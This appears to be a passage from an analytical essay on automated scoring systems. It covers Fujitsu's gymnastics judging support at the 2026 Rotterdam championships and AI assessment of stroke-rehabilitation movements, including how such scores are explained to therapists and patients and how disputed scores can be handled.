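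Someone still has to decide what the sport should reward. In August 2025 the committee wrote that Gatson-style hops without enough flight would earn no difficulty value. In September it decided that a hop with too little turn would still count, but one letter lower. No measurement could have settled which rule was fairer. The newsletters also contain requirements that nobody has turned into numbers. Gatson-style elements need a "clear and distinct hop", and gymnasts lose 0.1 on floor if their choreographic leaps and turns don't show artistry.

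### From settling disputes to advising on difficulty

Fujitsu and FIG captured competition data for their judging support system at the 2017 World Championships in Montreal and tested the system in Doha a year later. According to *FIG to Implement Fujitsu's Judging Support System*, they planned to support some of the scoring at the 2019 championships in Stuttgart and aimed to automate judges' scores from 2020.

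Support for judges arrived on time, but automated scoring did not. Judges in Stuttgart could officially use JSS on pommel horse, rings and the men's and women's vault, and by the 2023 championships in Antwerp it covered all ten apparatus. Officials in Antwerp consulted the system when a team filed an inquiry or when supervisors blocked a score, meaning they held it back for checking.

In 2025, the men's committee announced that the World Championships in Jakarta would expand the use of JSS to support the difficulty jury. A month before the championships, the committee was still validating elements for inclusion, so JSS covered every apparatus but not yet every element.

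Scoring can become stricter when a machine once used only for disputes begins to support all judging, even if neither the software nor the rules change. Teams file inquiries when they think a score is too low, so a machine consulted only for inquiries mostly raises scores. For example, a jury might wrongly credit 10 of 100 elements close to a limit and wrongly reject 5. If inquiries correct 4 of the 5 rejections, gymnasts as a group end up with credit for 9 more elements than they deserve. A perfectly accurate machine that checked all 100 would remove that surplus, and gymnasts would notice that 10 elements no longer counted.

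The committee's stated aims for JSS are accuracy and fairness, but its September newsletter gives no error rate. A single percentage wouldn't be enough, because "accuracy" could refer to the position of a joint, the size of an angle or the name of an element. If the system recognised 95% of elements correctly and its errors were independent, it would get all eight counted elements right in 66% of routines (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). At 99%, it would do so in 92% of routines. Gymnasts whose elements are close to a limit are most at risk, so a useful report would give the error rate for those cases separately.

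World Gymnastics has meanwhile tried to make its human judges more transparent. In March 2026, at a rhythmic gymnastics World Cup in Sofia, it used a Seiko system to display each judge's marks live for the first time. Morinari Watanabe, the federation's president, told FrancsJeux (2026) that this openness "strengthens trust between athletes, coaches and the public". The evidence for that is mixed at best, since disappointed students in Kizilcec's experiment trusted their grade less after seeing the individual marks behind it. Watanabe also said the system helps judges reach a consensus more quickly. If that means judges adjust their marks after seeing their colleagues', a panel of seven protects less against one judge's mistake.

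### The vaults in Rotterdam

The championships took place from 17 to 25 October 2026, and people in women's gymnastics had at least one chance to learn about the system beforehand. European Gymnastics' *Webinars summer 2026* (2026) advertised an hour-long session on real-time judging and JSS for 6 September, with Donatella Sacchi, president of the women's technical committee.

The most disputed ruling came in the women's vault final on 24 October. Ellie Black of Canada performed a handspring followed by a forward somersault with a full twist. She intended the somersault as a layout, with a straight body, but officials credited it as piked, or bent at the hips, which is worth less. She finished fifth with 13.966, while Skye Blakely of the United States won bronze with 14.166.

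The account of the downgrade comes from Rick McCharles, a career gymnastics coach who edits GymnasticsCoaching.com. In *Vault World Champion Rebeca Andrade* (2026), he attributes the ruling to "judges / Fujitsu" and insists that any gymnast would call the vault a layout.

The ruling may not have cost Black a medal. Credit for a layout would have raised her difficulty score, but she would probably have lost part of that gain in execution, because judges can deduct for bent hips in a layout. A gymnast's score in the vault final is the average of two vaults, so she needed a net gain of at least 0.4 on the disputed vault to draw level with Blakely and reach the podium. To overtake her teammate Lia-Monica Fontaine, who came fourth with 14.083, she needed a net gain of a little over 0.23.

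There is less evidence about Carlos Yulo of the Philippines, the defending champion in the men's vault. Suing (2026) reports in *Carlos Yulo Falls Short in Vault Title Defense at World Championships* that he scored 13.883 and finished seventh. Artur Davtyan of Armenia won with 14.850, and the bronze medallist scored 14.366. Suing mentions neither a downgrade nor the judging system.

The link between Yulo and JSS comes from another post by McCharles, *Fujitsu devaluing Body Position* (2026), which names Yulo and Black as gymnasts who expected credit for their usual vaults. McCharles published it on 28 October, but according to its date stamp he last edited it on 21 October, before either vault final, so the complaint must concern an earlier round. It doesn't show that a downgrade affected Yulo's result in the final, where he would have needed almost a full point more across his two vaults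 to match the bronze medallist.

The same date suggests that officials had already downgraded Black's vault before the final, and that she performed it again and got the same ruling. If so, officials were at least consistent. The Gymternet's *2026 World Championships Results* (2026) lists 13.433 for her vault in the all-around final but doesn't split that score into difficulty and execution, so it can't show whether officials downgraded that vault too.

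Neither World Gymnastics nor Fujitsu appears to have publicly explained these rulings or confirmed the system's role in them. The 2025 newsletter establishes that the men's committee wanted JSS to support the difficulty jury in Jakarta, but not that the women's jury in Rotterdam consulted the system about Black's vault or would have ruled differently without it.

### Was the machine responsible?

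McCharles, a knowledgeable coach who attended the event and follows the system closely, couldn't tell who or what had made the decision, and his explanation changed from post to post. On the day of the final he wrote that "the software should be changed". A day later, in *Summing-up Apparatus Finals* (2026), he blamed the women's technical committee for "wrongly devaluing" the vault and called for corrections to the Code. In early November he wrote that coaches in Rotterdam had assumed the software made officials stricter about layout and pike positions.

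That last post, McCharles's *Worlds 2026 Rotterdam Fujitsu Judging Support System Webinar Summary* (2026), introduces a webinar on JSS that lasted two hours and 40 minutes. McCharles says he supports what he calls the Fujitsu experiment but considers the software limited, and notes that it can't analyse curved lines of the body.

That limitation could matter a great deal for a layout. Gymnasts often hold a slightly rounded or arched shape in the air, which spreads the bend along the whole body. If the software joins the shoulder, hip and knee with straight lines, it will record the curve as a bend at the hip. When the body curves evenly through an angle φ between the shoulder and the knee, with the hip halfway along, each line points in the average direction of its half of the curve, so the two lines meet at a bend of φ/2. A gymnast whose body curves evenly through 50° would show the same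 25° bend as one who folds by 25° at the hips. A coach might call the first a layout and the second a pike. A body model with extra joints along the spine could distinguish the two shapes.

The criteria can have the same blind spot. The limit for the Russian giant uses a straight line from the shoulders to the base of the spine, so two gymnasts with differently rounded backs can get the same measurement.

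The software may also have measured the vaults correctly. McCharles asks whether World Gymnastics should change the share of the flight for which a gymnast must hold the position, since everyone has to bend their knees to land. A rule like this depends on when the flight begins and ends as well as on the angle. Suppose a gymnast is in the air for one second and must be straight for 75% of it. If she takes 0.1 seconds to open her body and starts preparing to land 0.2 seconds before touchdown, she is straight for 70% of the flight and gets no credit for the layout. She has missed by 0.05 seconds, or three frames of video at 60 frames per second. Judges working by eye would probably have credited her with the layout for years, without anyone breaking the rule on purpose.

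In that case the machine would be applying the rule as written, and the rule would be wrong. McCharles's complaint about another vault, the Cheng, is also about the rules. It too ends in a twisting forward somersault, but he points out that officials can't downgrade it to a pike. Two gymnasts with the same hip angle could therefore be judged differently because they approached the vaulting table differently. More accurate software would apply these inconsistent rules more reliably.

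Or officials may have decided to be stricter, with or without the machine. McCharles says that some vaults that had kept their value only weeks or months earlier lost it in Rotterdam, and he calls this "unethical and unfair". His observation fits all of these explanations, as well as the possibility that some gymnasts bent more than usual under pressure.

World Gymnastics could easily find out which explanation is right. It could publish the angles JSS recorded during Black's flight, next to the video and the limit officials applied. If the angles don't match the picture, the software was wrong. It could also run the software on recordings of the same vault from earlier in 2026. If the measurements are the same but the credit differed, officials changed the standard. If the jury recorded its own decision before looking at the system, that record would show whether any judge changed their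 mind after seeing its output.

The experienced judge Hardy Fink also left Rotterdam concerned about how officials had used the system. He wrote a paper listing many concerns and suggesting ways to bring JSS into line with the federation's goals and values. McCharles's *A Cautionary Look at the Fujitsu Judging Support System* (2026) reports that Fink's paper has gone to the decision makers at World Gymnastics and that he is collecting feedback. Both men are asking for a better system, which makes them harder for the federation to dismiss than critics who never wanted a machine at all.

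### What the human judges missed

A missed deduction at the same championships is an argument for more automation. In the final rotation of the men's all-around, Joe Fraser of Great Britain accidentally left a corner move out of his floor routine. McCharles describes the move as relatively unimportant and worth nothing in itself, but says the rules required a 0.3 deduction for leaving it out. None of the judges noticed. With the deduction, Daniel Marinov would have won bronze instead of Fraser. McCharles considers the missed deduction a bigger issue than Black's vault.

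I think he is right, because seeing the error requires no interpretation. People dispute how straight Black's body had to be, but anyone can check on video whether Fraser performed a corner move, and the deduction is a fixed amount. People watching a whole routine in real time are bad at noticing that something is missing, while a program can check for every item on a list.

However, the program has to have that item on its checklist. FIG describes JSS as recognising elements, and the move that Fraser omitted had no difficulty value. The men's committee also tightened the requirements for corner moves only in August 2025, and added a 0.3 deduction, effective from January 2026, for repeating a transition. Unless somebody had programmed these rules into JSS, it would have missed the error too, though an assistant with a printed list could have caught it.

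Small errors decide medals at this level. In the women's all-around, Kaylia Némour of Algeria finished fourth with 54.998, 0.034 behind Ke Qinqin of China. The execution score on each apparatus is the average of three judges' marks, so a change of 0.1 in one of those marks moves the score by about 0.033. A machine that removed random errors of this size would make the results fairer, but one that consistently misjudged rounded backs would make them less fair for every gymnast who vaults that way. With margins this small, that error could change where they place.

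### A sport without judges

Watanabe wants the technology to do much more than support judges. McCharles's *Watanabe* (2026), published less than two weeks after the championships, quotes him as saying, "Our dream is to have no judges, only computers and AI awarding scores". *Lessons From Rotterdam* (Rothwell, 2026) lists this dream among the podcast GymCastic's main takeaways from the event. Fujitsu and FIG had set a similar aim for 2020.

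McCharles would prefer computers to judge what they measure better than people, such as height, distance, alignment and angles, and humans to judge artistry and crowd appeal. That division fits the federation's rules, which set exact limits for some elements but nothing comparable for artistry. It would also address the doubts about artistry that Mazurova and colleagues heard in their interviews.

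Another reason to keep a panel, even for elements a machine can measure, is that its rulings give people something to compare the machine's scores with. Rotterdam became controversial because judges had credited Black's vault for years, so people had an independent idea of what it was worth. Without judges, that basis for comparison would gradually disappear. A new gymnast whose rounded layout had never earned full credit would have no earlier ruling to point to, and her coach would teach her a different shape. The federation would then see fewer complaints and might conclude that the problem had gone away.

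The current men's Code runs through the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics. If World Gymnastics wants the system to have a larger role at those Games, it has less than two years to publish error rates, decide what counts as a straight body and let gymnasts train to that standard. Rules can be changed quickly through newsletters, and several of the men's committee's decisions in September 2025 took effect immediately. But a month's notice would do little to help a gymnast who has spent years on a vault that will now count for less.

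### Snowboarding and figure skating

Other judged sports have published less. Standaert found no public comparison of the AI and human scores from the 2025 X Games snowboarding trial. A comparison would have been particularly useful because halfpipe judges mark a run largely on overall impression. They have no equivalent of the gymnastics Code, which gives each element a value and sets the angle at which it stops counting. A machine can measure how high a rider jumps above the pipe, but no written rule turns that height into points, so it has to learn the judges' preferences from past scores or follow a general description of good riding. Either way, close agreement with the panel would be nearly the only evidence that it works, and a single final with a handful of riders would provide very little of that evidence.

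In figure skating, cameras have mostly served television viewers. At the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, Omega, the official timekeeper, measured jumps for broadcasts, including their height and time in the air. These numbers make a performance easier to appreciate, but a skater can jump very high and still land more than a quarter of a turn short. A machine is most needed for judging rotation, which height and air time don't measure.

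A system that advises the technical panel on rotation has to find the direction of the blade when it touches the ice. A skater still turning three times a second as she lands rotates about 22° between frames of video shot at 50 frames per second. If the nearest frame shows her 80° short, she may have been anywhere from roughly 70° to 90° short when she landed, and the limit is 90°. At 200 frames per second, she rotates only about 5° between frames. In close calls, a faster camera would help the skater more than a better explanation of the slower camera's footage.

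## Explaining movement scores to patients and therapists

A stroke patient's score helps her therapist decide what she should practise next, whereas a skater's score helps decide who wins. Nobody else gains when the patient's score is too low, and she can try the movement again the next day. But she has to keep exercising for months, and the therapist is responsible for the plan. An explanation of the score is useful here if it helps one of them do something differently.

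### What a wrong score costs

A single wrong score does less harm in a clinic than in an Olympic final. The greater danger in rehabilitation is a home system that repeats the same mistake every day. Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment*, interviewed nine stroke therapists, who assessed patients only every two or three months because the process took so long. At 30 repetitions a day, a patient could do 1,800 in two months before a therapist noticed that the system had been scoring an incorrect movement as correct.

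Suppose a patient gets a cup to her mouth by leaning back and raising her shoulder. Therapists call this compensation, because other parts of the body make up for what the arm can't do. If the system passes the movement, she will practise the compensation, and her therapist, planning treatment from a wrong score, may move her on to harder exercises too soon. *A Point Cloud Transformer for Remote Monitoring and Automated Assessment* (2026) warns that exercising with incorrect posture for long periods may harm recovery. If the system instead fails a good movement, the therapist is again planning from a wrong score, and the patient may keep repeating an exercise she has mastered, or get discouraged and stop.

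The risk is greater when the person doing the exercise can't report a problem. *AI-Based Rehabilitation System for Congenital Muscular Torticollis* concerns babies with a tight neck muscle, whose caregivers exercise with them at home. Clinical experts questioned whether the prototype could reliably tell appropriate from inappropriate exercise, and whether caregivers would learn enough from it to correct a mistake.

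Even a correct score can mislead if it doesn't show how the patient moved. Ahmed and Rikakis (2026), in *Enhancing Clinician Decision-Making via Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Expert Fusion for Stroke Rehabilitation*, object that standard tests such as the Fugl-Meyer Assessment give as much credit for compensation as for restored movement. That seems too sweeping, since a patient loses points on the Fugl-Meyer if her elbow bends as she raises her arm. But the therapist can't tell from the number alone whether the elbow bent or the arm drifted, and the two may need different exercises.

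### From a camera to a rating

Some rehabilitation systems use a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. Others find the joints in ordinary video from a phone or webcam, which makes assessment more affordable, as Ismail-Fawaz, Devanne and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Standardized Benchmark for Skeleton-Based Rehabilitation Assessment Using Deep Learning*. Pereira, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Telerehabilitation via Skeletal Motion Prediction and Joint-Level Performance Assessment*, describe a home system that uses ordinary video, but leave clinical validation to future work.

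Lee and colleagues' system uses Microsoft's Kinect depth camera, which records joint positions 30 times a second. The software smooths these positions by averaging over five frames, then calculates features such as elbow angle, distance from wrist to head, spine tilt and wrist speed. It summarises each feature over the whole movement by its maximum, minimum, range, average and standard deviation. A neural network turns these numbers into ratings for range of motion, smoothness and compensation.

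Errors can arise before the data reach the network. Five frames last a sixth of a second, so averaging over them would completely remove a tremor of six cycles a second, even though the smoothness rating should reflect tremor, among other things.

The scoring guidelines also leave gaps that therapists have to fill themselves. For range of motion, a patient gets 1 if she moves less than halfway to the target and 2 if she reaches it, so it is unclear what score she should get for moving three-quarters of the way. For compensation, she gets 1 if one joint compensates and 0 if more than two do, which leaves out exactly two.

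Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches that two raters would get by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which they agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two therapists agree on 86% of movements and chance alone would give 46%, κ is 0.40/0.54, or about 0.74. Perfect agreement gives 1.

### A current system beside the therapists

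Ahmed and Rikakis's system, xAARA, scores the Action Research Arm Test, in which patients perform 19 tasks such as gripping and lifting objects. Therapists score each task from 0 to 3. Three cameras film the patient because one view often isn't enough. When clinicians tried out the recording equipment, they needed at least two views to assess some parts of a task, according to *Data Acquisition Through Participatory Design for Automated Rehabilitation Assessment* (2025).

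xAARA gives a score for the task and for each of four phases, such as grasping and releasing. It also lists faults in the movement and refers cases it is unsure about to a clinician. Ahmed and Rikakis tested it on 788 exercises by 88 stroke survivors.

| What is rated | κ between two therapists | κ between xAARA and the therapists' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 0.748 | 0.934 |
| Phase of the movement | 0.699 | 0.727 |
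| Faults in the movement | 0.273–0.666 | Not given |

The machine's 0.934 isn't directly comparable with the therapists' 0.748, because the machine was compared with a consensus and the therapists with each other. A therapist would also agree more with a consensus she had helped to form than with one colleague. Therapists can agree more closely than 0.748, as two occupational therapists did in *GRACE* (2025), a study of robots that help with personal care, where they reached at least 0.9 on standard arm tests.

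The last row matters most for explanations. Two therapists may both give a task a 2 but disagree about what was wrong with it. A list of faults is the part of the output a patient could act on, but also the part with the least reliable standard for training and testing.

The two therapists gave different scores for 124 of 904 tasks (13.7%). On those tasks, xAARA's score always matched one of theirs, and about 69% of the time it matched the first therapist's. Ahmed and Rikakis present this as a way of reducing subjectivity. It shows that the system avoids eccentric scores, but if one therapist gives a 2 and the other a 3, matching one of them doesn't establish which was right.

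Four clinicians who hadn't helped develop the system each reviewed 100 of its assessments. They agreed with every 0 and 1 and nearly every 2, but with only 67% of the 3s, the score for normal movement. They therefore disagreed most often with the score that, if wrongly given, could end treatment early. Reviewing an assessment took 2.5 minutes per task, compared with 2.7 for the therapists who scored the recordings from scratch, so a clinician who checks every assessment would save very little time.

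Checking only the uncertain cases would save more work, but that requires a reliable way to tell when the system may be wrong. xAARA combines its models by multiplying the probabilities they assign to each score. If ten models each give a score a 70% chance against one alternative, its combined probability is over 99.9% once the two products are rescaled to sum to 1. That confidence is justified only if the models' errors are independent, which is unlikely when they analyse the same videos.

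Ahmed and Rikakis report an average uncertainty of 0.023 on a scale where 1 means that all scores are equally likely. For a four-point score, this is 0.046 bits of entropy. The expected error rate can't exceed half the entropy in bits, so it is at most 2.3%, but the actual error rate was 5.8%. If both figures describe the same task scores, the system is overconfident and will fail to refer some of its mistakes.

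### Showing therapists what drove a rating

Min Hun Lee and his collaborators have studied what therapists do with such ratings. For *Co-Design and Evaluation of an Intelligent Decision Support System* (Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues, 2020), they designed a tool with stroke therapists and trained it on recordings of 15 patients and 11 healthy people bringing a cup to the mouth, reaching for a light switch and moving a cane forward.

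The tool selects the most informative features separately for each movement. In training, it loses 0.01 points for every feature it uses and one point for a wrong rating, so an extra feature is worth using only if it cuts the chance of an error by more than one percentage point. The therapist sees the top three features on a chart that compares the patient's affected arm with the other arm, which therapists use to judge what is normal for that patient. The tool also shows still images and graphs of how the joints moved. The chart shows features that the network used, but not how it combined them.

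Seven therapists from four rehabilitation centres, none of whom had labelled the training data, each rated 45 videos. They saw 15 with no help, 15 with the machine's ratings and 15 with the ratings and the analysis.

| | Video only | With rating | With rating and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among therapists (F1) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Trust in the information (1–7) | 4.60 | 3.83 | 4.73 |
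| Intention to use the tool (1–7) | 4.13 | 4.61 | 5.40 |
| Times they played or paused a video | 6.5 | 10.2 | 4.3 |
| Seconds per assessment | 79 | 98 | 98 |

The rise in agreement from 0.66 to 0.71 is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), but the rating alone accounts for more than half of it. The further gain from the analysis was not statistically significant (p = 0.19), and neither were the differences in trust. The therapists were more willing to use the full tool than video alone, which is the clearest benefit in their answers.

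Lee and colleagues measured agreement because experts often differ, but, as with sports judges, closer agreement doesn't show that the therapists' ratings got better.

Therapists replayed the video more when they were given a rating without reasons, apparently to check the rating, and less when they were given the analysis. One therapist described relying on the analysis instead of searching the video for clues. That saves effort, but the analysis can't show a fault that the system doesn't measure.

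The same therapist did catch such a fault when the tool misjudged a patient who leaned to one side. The therapist noticed that the listed features did not include sideways lean. A rating alone would have revealed the disagreement but not the missing feature. The therapists also learned to trust the tool more on range of motion than on compensation.

### Letting therapists correct the machine

A therapist who knows what a system has overlooked should be able to tell it. Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues (2021), in *A Human-AI Collaborative Approach for Clinical Decision Making on Rehabilitation Assessment*, added rules that therapists could edit for each patient. One initial rule for the cup exercise checks whether the wrist rises at least as high as the top of the spine. The rules give a movement the score

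P = (1/n) Σ min(f/τ, 1),

where n is the number of rules, f is the measured value and τ is the threshold. If a patient reaches 80% of one threshold and meets another, P is 0.9.

The system then averages the rule-based score with the neural network's score, giving more weight to whichever method has been more accurate. With weights of 0.58 for the rules and 0.81 for the network, a 0.9 from the rules and a 0.3 from the network would give 0.55. A therapist can trace and edit the rule-based score but not the network's, so the combined score is only partly traceable.

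Five therapists each spent 30 minutes adjusting the rules for three patients. For the average patient, they added about seven features, changed one threshold and rarely removed anything. The rules' F1 score rose from 0.58 to 0.76, and the combined system's rose from 0.83 to 0.91.

This is a large improvement, especially because a different therapist had supplied the ratings that counted as correct. However, the screen showed the therapists how much each change would improve the system's performance, for example by 17%. If the software calculated this from the ratings used in the final test, the therapists could see which changes brought the system's scores closer to the correct ones. A fairer test would apply the edited rules to new recordings of the same patients.

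The target was also one therapist's judgement. When two therapists rated these recordings, their agreement was κ = 0.69, so a system that closely matches one of them may be copying habits the other doesn't share. Lee and colleagues call for tests against several therapists' ratings.

### What would have changed the rating

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Suppose a patient raises her arm to 80° and the system rates the movement as limited. A feature ranking might list shoulder angle first, elbow angle second and trunk tilt third. From a counterfactual, she would learn that the system would have rated the movement as normal if she had raised her arm to 90°.

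Software finds a counterfactual by searching for a small change to the measurements that would change the model's rating. There may be several such changes, and some may be bad advice. The patient could gain the ten degrees by leaning back, which would improve the measured angle but make the movement worse. A useful counterfactual for her would also require her trunk to stay still. Even then, it would not show what her body can safely do, because it only describes the model's threshold.

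In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (2023), Lee and Chew compared feature rankings alone with feature rankings plus written counterfactuals. The participants were seven therapists, with an average of nearly 13 years' experience, and ten students with none. They watched videos of patients bringing a cup to the mouth, gave a first rating, saw the machine's rating and an explanation, and then gave a final rating. Each person made eight decisions with each kind of explanation. For each kind, the machine was right three times and wrong five times.

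With feature rankings alone, wrong ratings lowered the therapists' F1 score by 8.6 points compared with their first ratings, and the students' by 18.0. With counterfactuals added, the drops were 2.8 and 14.0 points.

Lee and Chew's headline result is that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong outputs by 21%. That figure is the net change in correct decisions, 29 out of 136. Their counts also make it possible to separate the machine's wrong ratings from its right ones:

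| Effect of adding counterfactuals | Therapists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong ratings accepted | 11 of 35 (31%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| More right ratings rejected | 6 of 21 (29%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

The students became more discerning, while the therapists mostly became more sceptical, rejecting right and wrong ratings at nearly the same increased rate. This scepticism helped them overall because the machine was usually wrong. If it had been right 85 times in 100 and the therapists had reacted in the same way, counterfactuals would have prevented about 5 errors and caused about 24. This calculation illustrates a risk but doesn't predict what would happen, because the counts are small and therapists would probably be less suspicious of a better machine.

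People liked counterfactuals less, even though they were more protective. They rated their trust in the system at 45.2 out of 100 with counterfactuals and 73.8 with feature rankings. They also found counterfactuals less useful and more frustrating, and took 75 seconds per decision with them instead of 57. Lee and Chew note that 45.2 is closer to the machine's real success rate of 37.5%. But a trust score isn't an estimate of accuracy, and the same drop in trust would have been a mistake if the machine had been right 90% of the time. A clinic that had chosen between the two explanations by questionnaire would have picked feature rankings, which led to more errors.

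The format may be part of the problem. The feature rankings came as a chart, while the counterfactuals were sentences with values such as 0.65 for a shoulder measurement. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactuals that gave a range instead of a single value. Only the ranges significantly increased people's reliance on the AI compared with no explanation, and the effect disappeared when the researchers hid important features. More reliance isn't necessarily better, but a range would better reflect measurement error in rehabilitation, where a camera can easily misplace an arm by a few degrees.

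### Do patients want what therapists want?

The students in Lee and Chew's experiment were not patients, and they rated other people's movements. We cannot learn from them or from the therapists what someone recovering from a stroke wants to know about her own arm.

Two therapists who reviewed the 2020 tool couldn't understand some feature names, such as "normalized trajectory distance of spine x". The clinical term is lateral spine flexion, but the therapists chose "leaning trunk to the side" because they wanted to discuss the results with patients.

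*Explainable AI in healthcare*, a systematic review, argues that explanations in rehabilitation, unlike an explanation of a single diagnosis, should guide the next step and stay consistent from one session to the next. They also have to make sense to both clinicians and patients, but the two can receive different explanations. A therapist deciding whether to change an exercise could use the shoulder angle, the amount of trunk lean, the trend since the last visit and the system's uncertainty. The patient might need only "Keep your back against the chair and lift a little higher." Both explanations should come from the same measurement so that the therapist can check the advice.

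Current home systems don't always show patients how to correct a movement. *AI-Based Stroke Rehabilitation Domiciliary Assessment System with ST_GCN Attention* (2025) describes feedback that combines scores, trends over time, therapists' comments and a heat map drawn on the patient's skeleton. The trend could encourage a patient whose progress is too small to change a coarse score, but the heat map doesn't show her whether to bend her elbow or straighten it.

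Language models can turn measurements into ordinary sentences. *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (2026) cites a 2025 system by Tang, Abedi and colleagues that prompts a language model to assess exercises and write feedback. But a fluent sentence can describe a fault that isn't there, as written comments on dives have already shown. A patient at home would have trouble noticing the error, particularly if a stroke has affected her sense of where her arm is. Developers could reduce the risk by letting the model rephrase only measurements and instructions that a therapist has approved.

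Plain wording won't suit every patient, since a stroke can impair language or sight. *Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare* cites research on disability that supports adapting explanations to each person. For some patients, a short video of the correct movement may be clearer than a verbal explanation.

### Does explanation help patients recover?

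The usual argument for explanation in this field is that it builds trust. *Collaborative AI for precision neurorehabilitation* states that adoption will remain limited unless patients, families and clinicians trust the system, and treats explainability as part of trustworthiness. *Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Management of Spasticity*, a review of research on abnormally tight muscles, cites evidence that explanations increase clinicians' trust but that complex or contradictory ones may undermine it.

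Most of the direct evidence is what professionals say they would do. All four outside clinicians who reviewed xAARA were willing to adopt it. Clark, DelVecchio and colleagues found that, after a webinar and discussion on the subject, 88% of rehabilitation therapists agreed at least somewhat that AI tools could improve therapy. Neither result shows that therapists went on to use such a tool or that their patients benefited.

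None of these studies tested whether an explanation made patients exercise more, move better or recover further. Ahmed and Rikakis used recordings from single sessions, and Lee's therapists rated videos without treating the people in them. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Prediction and Management of Stroke Rehabilitation* recommends that clinicians be able to explain a proposed change in training, including the uncertainty and the alternatives. But it finds that few studies have tested whether such measures improve safety or care in practice.

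Explaining scores to patients could motivate or discourage them. One therapist expected that showing patients their progress would motivate them, and a patient who knows which movement to correct may practise better. But an accurate explanation can also show someone who has worked hard for a month that her arm has barely improved, and she might stop exercising even if she understands the score perfectly.

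A trial could settle this by giving patients the same exercises and the same automated scores, and randomly assigning them to receive no explanation, an empty one or a specific correction. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, the trial would need about 64 patients in each, or 192 in all. The researchers would count the repetitions patients completed and, after a few months, have a therapist who didn't know which group each patient was in test their arms. They shouldn't use the machine's own score to measure recovery, because patients who practise with the machine every day may learn to score higher without moving any better.

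## How to handle a disputed score

A patient whose score is disputed can repeat the movement the next day. A gymnast in a final has only one attempt at her routine, and her coach has two minutes to question the score. That is too little time to decide what counts as evidence or who makes the final decision, so organisers have to settle both beforehand.

### Before the event

Organisers should publish the rules as the software applies them, because these can differ from the rulebook. For example, Major League Baseball's guide to its Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) system, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), gives the dimensions of the flat strike zone that the machine uses in place of the rulebook's three-dimensional one. The flat zone stands over the middle of home plate, is 17 inches wide and extends from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. When the league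 tested a zone at the front of the plate, slow curveballs that clipped its edge counted as strikes even though they landed in the dirt.

The guide also describes the zone that umpires had been calling, which extended from 24.2% to 55.6% of the batter's height. For a batter six feet tall, it reached about 2 inches lower and 1.5 inches higher than the machine's zone. Yet with a count of two balls and two strikes, the two zones had almost equal areas (449 and 443 square inches), because the umpires' zone was more rounded. A league that compared only the areas would have missed that some pitches near the edges were getting different calls.

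The guide gives no margin of error for the position of a pitch. Organisers should publish one for every measurement that can decide a score.

They also need to know how much stricter the machine will be. They can find out by running it on last season's recordings and counting how many credited elements would lose their value. If many would, athletes need time to retrain. FIG's men's technical committee wrote in its third newsletter that it would keep defining "technical mastery" and build the definitions into the Judging Support System and its educational material. This helps gymnasts if the educational material reaches them well before the software applies the definitions.

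Scoring software should be frozen and inspected before major competitions, as gymnastics apparatus already is. FIG's *Technical Regulations 2026* forbid changes to competition apparatus in the two years before an Olympics. At world championships, a specialist from a testing institute inspects the apparatus before training in the arena begins and writes a detailed report on any problems. A change in how software measures a straight body could lower a gymnast's score as much as a change to the vaulting table. Developers would still need to fix obvious bugs during a freeze, and organisers could publish each fix along with the earlier rulings it would have changed.

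Finally, organisers must establish who makes the final decision. FIG's *2027 Technical Regulations* require a scoring assistance system, where applicable, for the "determination or review" of difficulty scores at world championships and Olympics. That wording covers both a system that sets the score, which judges must then check for mistakes, and one that checks the judges' scores. FIG's *Appendix to the Codes of Points* (2026) leaves the final decision to a person. When the system flags a possible error, the president of the superior jury, which oversees the judges, contacts the judges concerned. They may change their score, and if they don't, the president may overrule them.

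### What to record

The appendix also has a good safeguard against officials copying one another. At each apparatus, a supervisor must enter their own difficulty score before seeing the judges' scores. If the supervisor's score differs too much from the judges', the scoring system blocks the result. The president and one or two supervisors who had no part in the original score then review the video.

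The limits are stricter for scores that are too high. In an apparatus final, the system blocks a difficulty score that is at least 0.1 above the supervisor's or at least 0.5 below it. A gymnast whose score is 0.4 too low therefore gets no automatic review. The difference is partly reasonable, because her team can file an inquiry, while rival teams can't question a score that is too high. But an inquiry only helps if her coach can tell within two minutes that the score is too low.

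For each ruling by an automated judge, organisers should keep the footage from every camera, the joint positions, the frame that the software measured, the result with its margin, and the rule applied. They should also record the software version, since an update could change the result. Each human judge should record her mark before she sees the machine's, because judges tend to shift their marks towards it.

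FIG requires the president to record every intervention and every changed score in a report to the secretary general within 30 days. Publishing that part of the report would let teams check whether officials had treated similar routines alike.

The record also has to show when the system made no measurement. In baseball's 2025 spring trial, the system failed to track 4 of 88,534 pitches. If this happens on a challenged pitch, the scoreboard shows "Call Stands" and the team keeps its challenge. If the problem continues, the umpire tells both managers that the system is out of use, and this is announced in the stadium. At Wimbledon in 2025, players were not told that the system there was out of use.

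### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Suppose a panel credits an element and the machine rejects it. Officials can find the cause by asking four questions in the order below.

| Question | How to check | What to do if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the measurement wrong? | Someone who doesn't know either ruling marks the joints by hand, using another camera | Correct the score and look for the same error in other athletes |
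| Did the developers encode the rule wrongly? | An official applies the written rule to the measurement by hand | Correct the score, then check every other score that the faulty rule affected |
| Did this panel make a mistake? | Other judges apply the written limit to the video without knowing either ruling | Correct the panel's score |
| Have panels long been more lenient than the written rule? | Measure similar performances from past events and see how panels ruled | Decide which standard applies, and announce any change well before enforcing it |

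Officials should check the software's measurements before they review the panel's scores, because a wrong measurement can look like a judging error. If they started with the panel, they might tell good judges to be stricter because the software had marked an athlete's hip in the wrong place.

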